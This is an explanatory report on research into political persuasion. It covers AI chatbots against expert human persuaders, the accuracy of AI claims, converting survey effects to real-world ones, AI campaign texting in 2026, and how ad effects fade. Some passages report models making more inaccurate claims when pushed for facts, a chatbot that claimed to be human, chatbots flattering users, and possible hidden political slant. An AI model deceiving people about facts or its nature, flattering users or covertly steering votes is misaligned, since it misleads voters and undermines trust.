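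One study in that collection, later extended in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), measured choices instead of opinions. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question trivia quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a person. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7 per cent against 35.4. However, the human persuaders were ordinary Prolific participants, and few people feel strongly about a trivia question.

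Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

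The researchers recruited 132 members of the public as human persuaders, and held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation.

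| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 |
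| AI at human length and speed | – | – | Level with the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | – | – | About 13 to 14 |

The range for AI reflects two ways of combining the experiments. Skill clearly matters, since the tournament winners were 50 per cent more effective than members of the public. But when each human persuader's effect was estimated separately, the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was still far below AI's effect. AI had the largest effect on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

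In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Their effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's in the same experiment before coaching, and 4.1 points smaller after.

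The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI's advantage was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

### Giving money

People can report a new opinion without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

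Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. More of the people who talked to the AI gave something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence gap between them (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Canvassers normally talk to people, but here they had to type to strangers without pasting in prepared text. The test shows that AI was the better fundraiser in a text chat with small sums at stake, but not how it would do against the same canvassers on a doorstep.

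### Why results from advertisements do not carry over

Much of the difference between the AI's 13 or 14 points and the near-zero effects of campaign contact comes from what the experiments measured, so the difference alone does not show that AI has transformed persuasion. The field experiments mostly concerned votes in general elections, where party labels and months of news coverage have already settled most choices. The AI experiments mostly concerned policies that many participants had probably thought little about, and they measured opinion within minutes.

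Chen and colleagues compared AI and advertising in the same kind of survey. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and assigned them to one of two American issues. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower university fees that states charge residents. Participants assigned to it watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or chatted with one of four models. The campaign-style video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people supporting the policy, so they are not comparable with points on the 0–100 agreement scale.

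A short video therefore moved 13.5 people in every hundred on this policy, while the advertisements for presidential candidates that Coppock and colleagues tested moved intended votes by 0.7 points. The two experiments used different samples and questions, but the difference between their results is far larger than the AI's lead over the video. The AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as the video.

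The second comparison is weaker. A survey fault replaced the video against a higher minimum wage with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their own earlier experiment. An advertisement in that experiment moved 9.7 people in a hundred, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models moved 13.6 in a hundred, so the adjustment roughly doubles AI's lead on this issue, from 3.9 to 7.7.

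Neither comparison matches the time spent on each side. Chen and colleagues' models wrote a median of 614 words in seven exchanges, and a person reading and replying gives the subject much more attention than someone watching a video for under a minute. In conversation, the persuader can also answer a person's particular objections, unlike an advertisement, so findings about advertisements do not set an upper limit on the effect of conversation. Likewise, a large effect in conversation does not mean that the same model would make a campaign's leaflets or videos effective. The 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but their readers were paid to read them, unlike most people who receive leaflets.

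In November 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment on 6,157 people with three newer models and Grok 4, which they had already tested in August. The models always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, moving 18.7 people in a hundred, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. The standard errors of these averages are between 3 and 5 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the order was the same on both issues. The difference between two models can be about as large as the difference between a model and an advertisement. The models also moved more people towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. People with different views received different arguments, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether that difference came from the models or their audiences.

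### The number of claims

The leading explanation for AI's advantage is that it gives people more information. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. In the 2025 experiments, the instructions that led models to make more of these claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions, or 75 per cent among commercial models.

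The 2026 experiments extend the pattern to human persuaders. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited its length and speed. Across 13 groups of people and machines, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no clear difference. The participants' ratings fit this pattern. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7.

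Extra claims probably have diminishing returns. At 0.3 points each, the 25 claims that the limited AI left out would have added 7.5 points, but the limit reduced its effect by only 4.2 points.

It is still unclear whether the claims cause the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions and speed limits, not claims, and the limit on the AI made its messages both shorter and slower. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest whatever the argument. The data also don't show how additional claims might persuade people. Each could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person, or people could take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

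Chen and colleagues found evidence that complicates the explanation. They gave models the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which was to rely on information, and on average it made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5 moved 11.0 people in a hundred with it and 20.4 without it. The researchers also had another model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, while urging people to act, such as by calling their representative, went with larger shifts.

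Those ratings do not refute the explanation. A model can make forty checkable claims without citing a source for any of them, so rating its use of sources and numbers is different from counting its claims. Chen and colleagues also warn that the relationships may not be causal, since a model may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced. Their result for the instruction itself is stronger evidence of causation because they assigned the instruction at random. It suggests that the advice to use more facts works for some models but not others, and that a persuader would have to test it again with each new release.

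### The accuracy of what AI tells people

If making more claims makes an AI more persuasive, it matters whether those claims are true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent met that threshold. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

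The most persuasive models and instructions produced less accurate claims. When told to concentrate on information, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in a conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten false or doubtful claims instead of about two. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a model over two years older.

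The falsehoods do not appear to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up supporting information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. More plausibly, a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor judges of which claims to believe. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people resisted false answers much more often than true ones, but there they could draw on their own knowledge of the subject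 and stood to lose money if they were wrong.

An AI can be persuasive without being inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The accuracy of a persuasive AI therefore depends largely on how its developer built it and what the person using it told it to do.

### Who took part and what they reported

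All these participants had chosen to do paid research online. People who would never sign up for a political discussion may respond differently, and it is unclear how many people would have one without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. Reweighting cannot correct for differences in people's willingness to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine, because the census does not record it.

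The effects also come from unusually attentive conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments on policy. No rival message distracted participants, and the human persuaders were strangers to them. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the people in the table above.

Most of the outcomes are opinions that participants reported a few minutes after someone had plainly tried to change them, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The control groups do not remove this problem, because their members had no persuader to please. The donation test and the quiz are partly reassuring, because participants' choices in both cost them money. It is also partly reassuring that some of the change in opinion was still measurable months later, although most of it had gone. But £1 is a small stake, and neither test involved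 a vote.

The models in these experiments are already becoming dated, as the latest conversations took place in May 2026. The average effect of AI rose from 9.4 points in the *Science* experiments to about 13 or 14 in the later ones, but this rise is a poor measure of progress in the models. The later experiments used only ten issues and gave every model the instruction that had worked best before, while the earlier average included weak models and weak instructions. The newer models show no clear advance over the 15.9 points that the best combinations reached in 2025.

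## Adjusting survey results for how many people are reached

A survey experiment measures a message's effect on people who have just paid attention to it. To forecast the message's effect in public, an analyst must account for how much weaker the effect is in daily life and how few people may see the message. These two corrections can be far larger than the difference between a good persuader and a poor one.

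Survey participants are volunteers who have to watch the advertisement and who answer questions before they have had time to forget it or hear a reply. In the advertising archive used in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), the analysis also left out people who failed an attention check before the video began. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chat transcripts from paid survey participants with those from people who had clicked on an advertisement. The paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage.

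### From 1.51 points to 0.015

The survey-to-field conversion is the number by which researchers divide a survey effect to predict the effect of one real-world exposure. Hewitt and colleagues put it at roughly 100 for television advertising. They calculated this number from the cost per vote, and no experiment measured it directly.

They began with the estimate by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw that a campaign in a typical US Senate race gains one net vote for every $200 it spends on television. A net vote is one vote added to the margin between the candidates. Hewitt and colleagues then assumed that showing an advertisement once to one viewer costs about 3 cents and that half of viewers vote, which makes 6 cents for each voter. The $200 therefore buys

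200 / 0.06 ≈ 3,333 showings to voters

for one net vote, so each showing moves the margin by 0.03 points. When a candidate takes a point of vote share from an opponent, the margin grows by two points. The effect of one showing on the candidate's share is therefore half of 0.03, or 0.015 points.

In the survey experiments, the average advertisement for a 2020 race below the presidency raised the candidate's vote share by 1.51 points. Participants had rated their likelihood of voting for the candidate from 0 to 10, and for this figure the researchers counted 6 or more as a vote and 5 as half a vote. Dividing one effect by the other gives

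1.51 / 0.015 ≈ 100.

The published appendix used 1.53. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this to 1.51, which leaves the conversion at about 100.

For presidential advertising, the conversion depends on the estimated price per vote. The average survey effect on the same scale was 1.07 points. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's price of $365 per presidential vote gives a conversion of about 130, while the $170 that the economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti estimated in 2018 gives about 60. Spenkuch and Toniatti also estimated the effect of advertising directly, without using its price. Hewitt and colleagues convert that estimate to 0.017 points per showing, which again gives about 60. However, the figure they start from, a gap of 0.304 points between the candidates for ten showings per adult, works out at 0.015 points per showing and a conversion of about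 70.

### What the conversion assumes

The 0.015 estimate depends on a sound comparison of neighbouring television markets and on a guess about the price of a showing. If a showing costs twice as much as Hewitt and colleagues assumed, $200 buys half as many showings, the estimated effect of each one doubles, and the conversion falls to 50.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw used election results, so their estimate already reflects any fading before viewers voted. An analyst who divides a survey effect by 100 and then multiplies by the share retained counts that fading twice.

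The conversion also covers only one showing, and campaigns show advertisements many times. In a Senate race with 5 million voters, showing an advertisement 100 times to each voter at 6 cents per showing would cost $30 million. At $200 per net vote, that would yield 150,000 net votes, or 1.5 points of vote share, which is the effect the survey found after a single viewing. This assumes the hundredth showing works as well as the first, which is unlikely. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) extends the point to all the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Any one advertisement is a tiny part of that total, so small effects in experiments are consistent with political attitudes that come overwhelmingly from persuasion. They are equally consistent with attitudes that come from other sources, so the argument gives no estimate of persuasion's total effect.

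Hewitt and colleagues also assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between survey and field. To their knowledge nobody has tested this, because a test would require field estimates for a large number of advertisements. The assumption would fail if, for example, the effects of the advertisements that did best in surveys also faded fastest.

Specialists' estimates vary widely. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a survey effect would carry over to YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, which means dividing by about 7. The lowest was 1 per cent, equivalent to Hewitt and colleagues' division by 100, and the highest was 60 per cent. A 5-point survey effect could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 3 points in the field.

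### How unequally exposure is spread

Reach varies much more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online content, argues that researchers should therefore study audiences as closely as messages. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Hewitt and colleagues' archive supports the claim about persuasiveness. The standard deviation of true effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement two standard deviations above average is only about twice as persuasive as an average one. If 10 million people see an average message and 100,000 see one that is twice as persuasive, the average message has fifty times the total effect.

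The total number of people reached can still mislead, because a few of them may account for most of the exposure. For example, before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. From this sample they estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts in the eight months before the election.

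Yet 1 per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month the median user saw none. These exposures were much more concentrated than exposures to ordinary politics on the same platform, where the top 1 per cent accounted for 24 per cent of exposures to posts from news organisations and 37 per cent of exposures to posts from politicians. The 70 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 15 people, while the 98 per cent figure is based on about 150 and is more reliable.

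The Russian posts also went mostly to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans were shown about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, mainly because accounts they already followed had shared the posts. In the final month, users were shown an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, a figure raised by the heaviest users, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. These figures count every post that appeared in a feed, whether or not the user read it.

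Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's policy views, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote among these users by −0.18 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The upper end is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so an effect that large would be less than 0.2 points across all adults. The estimate is also observational, since nobody assigned the posts at random. The pattern of exposure is therefore stronger evidence than the vote estimate that the effect was small. Neither kind of evidence covers Facebook, the hacking of politicians' emails, or any damage the later controversy did to trust in elections.

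### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

The essay's comparison holds between messages of the same kind, but across different kinds of persuasion, the effect per person can vary as much as reach does. A conversation with an AI may change someone's views a hundred times as much as one showing of an advertisement, but the person has to agree to have the conversation.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues included this adjustment in their estimate of the risk from chatbots. In their first experiment, both a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for lower university fees for immigrants without legal status. Five weeks later, support was still about 5 points higher among people who had received either treatment. The researchers then estimated how much it would cost to achieve that effect outside a survey.

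For the video, they used the most pessimistic expert's view that 1 per cent of the effect would survive, which leaves 0.05 points. Campaign practitioners gave them a price of $50 per 1,000 views for the 2024 election. For the chatbot, they bought Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to it, first without payment and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of hiring people through Prolific.

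| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect after five weeks (points of support) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, volunteers paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but the assumptions heavily favour it. They cut the video's effect by 99 per cent and leave the chatbot's unchanged, even though the Facebook and Instagram figures count anyone who typed a single message. If the video kept 14 per cent of its effect, the median expert's estimate, its cost per person would fall from $100 to about $7. If the chatbot lost half its effect outside the survey, its cost would double. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call the calculation a bounding exercise. The paper also counts the people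 persuaded as votes, but they are new supporters of a policy, and changing a vote for president would probably cost much more.

The chatbot's main weakness was that it reached few people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (about one in 113) had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. At 5 points per conversation, the average effect on everyone who saw the invitation is 0.044 points, almost the same as the 0.05 assumed for one view of the video. A conversation has a hundred times the effect of a video view, but so few people accept the invitation that the average effects are similar. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Inviting 130 million adults on Facebook and Instagram would persuade about 57,000, if the response rate held.

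These calculations date from May 2025. Newer models have outperformed campaign-style videos in surveys, which lowers the cost per person persuaded, but a more persuasive model does not make strangers more willing to start a conversation with it.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 congressional elections, some American campaigns have used AI systems to text voters and converse with anyone who answers. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic consulting firm Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7 per cent. Both rates are close to the one in 113 that Chen and colleagues found with a different kind of invitation.

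If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points on a 100-point agreement scale, as in a typical survey experiment, the average shift among everyone Vector texted would be about 0.12 points. The true average could be lower, since people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. The shift could also be larger among the few who engage deeply; the firm says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. The firm trained its system in deep canvassing, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, this method worked less well for AI than a simple instruction to persuade.

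The reply rates measure how many people talked to the AI, not whether it changed anyone's mind. CBS News reports no control group for either campaign, and Chen and colleagues counted the conversations their advertisements produced but did not measure people's opinions afterwards.

The low reply rate also makes a randomised test difficult. Suppose a conversation changes the votes of 5 in every 100 people. With 1.2 per cent replying, the effect on everyone texted is 0.06 points, and by Lehr's rule an experiment would need about 11 million people in each group to detect it. With a placebo group, it would need only 1,600 conversations in each group, or about 133,000 texts. If only a tenth of those who replied answered a later survey, each group would need about 1.3 million texts. A firm the size of Vector could just about run this experiment, but it would use most of a season's messages.

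Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of campaign contact on an issue they cared about. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people rated the AI version as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Contact that openly aimed to persuade drew similar objections.

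Willingness to take part is not among the five outcomes on which the AI did worse, so dislike of the practice may not reduce the number of conversations. It also doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human, both immediately and five weeks later. Participants in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study knew that the conversation they were considering would involve AI, but most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with one. Dislike of the practice may therefore hurt a campaign later, if voters find out.

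### Chatbots that people already consult

These limits apply to a persuader who has to find an audience, but general-purpose chatbots already have one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six of the main services in March 2025. According to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, about half of American adults now use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. That is roughly 55 million Americans. If 1 per cent of them asked about an election, they would hold about 550,000 conversations, nearly sixteen times the number of conversations that Vector's 3 million texts produced.

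Some voters already consult chatbots about their ballots. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his with ChatGPT. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for less prominent contests, which local newspapers no longer cover well. Television advertising also has its largest effects in such contests. People who ask a chatbot a question want to read the answer, which makes their situation more like a survey experiment than a television advertisement, so dividing the survey effect by 100 would probably understate the chatbot's effect.

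Whoever controls a chatbot's answers could therefore reach voters without buying advertisements or sending texts. A company could favour one side on purpose, or training could produce an unintended slant. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence on people at Johns Hopkins University, said that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, so outsiders can hardly know what biases affect the answers. OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral, and ChatGPT told Johnson that it should not tell him how to vote.

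Reaching a large audience does not by itself produce a large shift in opinion. The chatbots in the survey experiments argued openly for one side, but a slant that users did not notice would have to be milder, and its effect could be much smaller. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser, and Batista expects it to make voters more confident in the choice they were already leaning towards. That would strengthen opinions on both sides without changing the balance between them, unless a developer deliberately pushed in one direction. Some voters compare answers from different chatbots, which could expose a slant in one of them, but Batista has seen no evidence that this works.

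## Adjusting for time: how quickly the effects of ads and news fade

Advertising that airs in September can affect a November election only if part of its effect lasts until then. In studies of ads and news, the share of the effect that remains ranges from none after a day to about half after a month.

### Rick Perry's advertisements

In January 2006, Rick Perry was running for re-election in Texas, with a primary in March. His campaign let researchers randomize when and how heavily it advertised. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of this experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising.

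The experiment covered 18 of Texas's 20 media markets, which are areas whose homes receive the same television stations. The researchers grouped similar markets, then randomly chose when in a three-week period each market's advertising would start and how much airtime it would get. The main commercial showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of Texas. Every day, callers asked randomly chosen voters whom they supported, without mentioning the advertising. They called the same voters again five weeks later, just before the primary.

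At the heaviest volume, television ads immediately raised Perry's standing by about 6 points. On average, support was 4.73 points higher in the week when the ads aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. A week later, the ads' effect was −0.17 points, and no gain remained by the primary. Radio ads had no detectable effect, though their volume varied too little for a good test.

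J-PAL calculates that the heaviest advertising cost less than $5 per person persuaded, based on spending of about $3 million a week and a shift of 5 per cent in an electorate of 14 million, or 700,000 people. That is a very low price, but the support lasts only about a week.

The experiment is better evidence that the effect was short-lived than that it ended within seven days. With only 18 markets, a modest effect could remain even if the estimate is near zero. The researchers, quoted in The Journalist's Resource, call the effects a week later "smaller and statistically equivocal" and report none after that.

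The effects of interest groups' ads have faded even faster. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of television ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The voters received a seemingly unrelated survey while the ads were still running, one day after they stopped, or three days after. Three of the ads barely moved opinion at any point. A fourth did, but its effect was gone within a day.

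### Fitting a curve

Experiments like these measure an effect at a few moments. To compare an ad bought in September with one bought in November, an analyst needs a curve that gives the share retained after any number of days. The simplest is exponential, in which the effect loses the same proportion every day:

share retained after t days = e^(−δt)

Here δ is the rate of decay, and the half-life is 0.693/δ. At a rate of 0.1 per day, for example, the effect halves about every seven days.

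Psychologists who study how people forget words and facts have found that other curves fit better, because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, applied several of these curves to advertising. One of them, a form of the Weibull function, replaces the number of days with its square root:

share retained after t days = e^(−δ√t)

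Another, the power function, is (t + 1)^(−δ), which also drops steeply and then levels off.

Hill and colleagues fitted the curves to a telephone survey of about 12,000 people, conducted between 1 September 2000 and the presidential election that November. Different people answered each day, so the researchers could match each person's preference with the ads that had aired in that person's media market up to the evening of the interview. They measured advertising as the difference between the two candidates in how often the average household would see their ads. Campaigns advertise less at weekends, and these regular dips helped to separate the effect of recent ads from that of older ones.

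Before choosing any curve, they compared recent ads with older ones. Per viewing, ads from the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of ads from the previous six weeks. The fitted decay rates were 0.071 for the exponential curve, 0.494 for the square-root curve and 0.616 for the power curve. The table shows what each curve implies for ads that air six weeks, two weeks or two days before a vote.

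| Curve | Time to lose half | Left after 2 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 days | 87% | 37% | 5% |
| Square-root | 2 days | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| Power | 2 days | 51% | 19% | 10% |
| Exponential with a four-day half-life | 4 days | 71% | 9% | 0.1% |

The last row is there because Hill and colleagues summarise their result as a half-life of about four days, and readers often assume that a half-life stays constant. None of their fitted curves has a four-day half-life. An exponential curve with that half-life would leave almost nothing after six weeks, but they conclude that some of the effect lasts at least that long. A single half-life cannot describe an effect that fades more slowly over time. On the square-root curve, the effect halves in two days, halves again over the next six, and halves a third time over the ten after that.

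Suppose a campaign buys the same amount of advertising six weeks, two weeks and two days before a vote, and each purchase adds 2 points of vote share on the day it airs. On the square-root curve, the three purchases add 0.08, 0.31 and 0.99 points on election day, about 1.4 in total. On the exponential curve, they add 0.10, 0.74 and 1.74 points, about 2.6 in total. The curves give similar results for the earliest purchase because almost all of its effect has faded by election day on both. They differ much more for advertising in the last two weeks, when campaigns spend most.

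The data only mildly favour the curves in which decay slows over time. The survey answers are about four times as probable under the square-root curve as under the exponential one. Each curve's rate of decay is also uncertain. For the exponential curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no fading to a half-life of three and a half days. The evidence that effects fade is stronger than that interval implies, because every curve that allowed for fading fitted better than a model without it. The simple comparison of recent and older ads also supports fading, and it does not depend on any curve.

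The estimated rate of decay depends on the model's specification. In an earlier version of the paper, which John Sides quoted in Washington Monthly before the 2012 election, 50 to 75 per cent of the effect was gone within a week and almost all of it within two. The published square-root curve leaves 16 per cent after two weeks. When Hill and colleagues applied their models to the 2012 presidential race, they found a half-life of about three days, from a sample 60 per cent as large.

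These ads were not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on whether the researchers accounted for whatever else changed when advertising did. They controlled for each week's news and for local campaigning in the last 14 days. They also found no significant effect among people who watched no television news, whose preferences should not respond to ads. But that group had only 864 people, too few to rule out an effect as large as everyone else's.

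### The last week and the lesser races

Hill and colleagues then simulated six weeks of advertising in which one candidate's ads reach the average household twice a day and the opponent's reach it once. In a presidential race, the candidate with more advertising gains about 1.9 points from the last week's ads and about 2.1 points from those of the five weeks before. Roughly half of the surviving effect comes from the final week, and an ad in that week adds nearly five times as much to it as an earlier one. The estimate for the earlier weeks is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 3.2 points. The even split also assumes constant spending, but campaigns usually advertise more towards the end, which would increase the last week's share.

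In races for governor and Congress, the effects of ads were larger at first but faded faster. The researchers studied these races with an online survey of 3,002 people in five Midwestern states during the 2006 elections. The same two-to-one advantage had an effect of about 2.5 points on the day the ads aired, compared with 0.5 in the presidential race. This effect had a half-life of only one or two days and was gone after about five. Ads from the week before the interview had an effect of 4.9 points on the day of the interview, compared with 0.03 points for ads from the five weeks before that.

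Campaigns rarely advertise on election day, and the effect in the lesser races falls by about half overnight. By the time people vote, the total effect of the six-week advantage is 2.6 points in those races and 2.9 in the presidential race, even though the immediate effect is much larger in the lesser races. However, few of the 2006 contests had much early advertising, so a small lasting effect could easily have gone undetected.

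Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in lesser races "can be rented in these elections but not bought". They cite Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising, against Jerry Brown's $25 million. She led until mid-September, when Brown began to spend, and then lost badly. One race is weak evidence, since she might have lost for many reasons, but the result fits what we would expect if the effects of ads fade quickly.

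To test whether such brief changes of opinion affect anything besides survey answers, the researchers compared advertising in 2000 with official election results in about 3,000 counties. Per viewing, ads that aired the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on the vote as earlier ones, so people evidently vote on opinions that would have vanished a week later.

Brief effects can therefore decide an election if they come at the right time. In the last week of the 2000 campaign, the average household in the contested states could see about 25 of George W. Bush's ads a day and 20 of Al Gore's. Hill and colleagues estimate that this advantage gave Bush 0.64 points, far more than his margin in Florida. In Ohio in 2006, the Republican congresswoman Deborah Pryce held her seat by less than one point. Using the same model, they estimate that a late advertising advantage gave her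 2.2 points, with a standard error of 1.1.

### Slower fading in survey experiments

People who read an argument in a survey retain more of its effect. Coppock estimates from such experiments that a third to a half remains after ten days. He writes that there is only limited evidence on whether effects last or fade beyond that.

Some of that evidence comes from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), which reports two experiments, one with members of the public and one with policy professionals, on five articles, including the one by Rand Paul on a flat tax. Reading an article moved opinion on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Roughly half of the effect had gone after ten days, but the rest remained after a month. If the effect had followed the exponential curve and kept halving every ten days, only an eighth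 would have been left by then. Opinion on subjects that the articles did not discuss hardly moved, so readers were responding to the particular argument.

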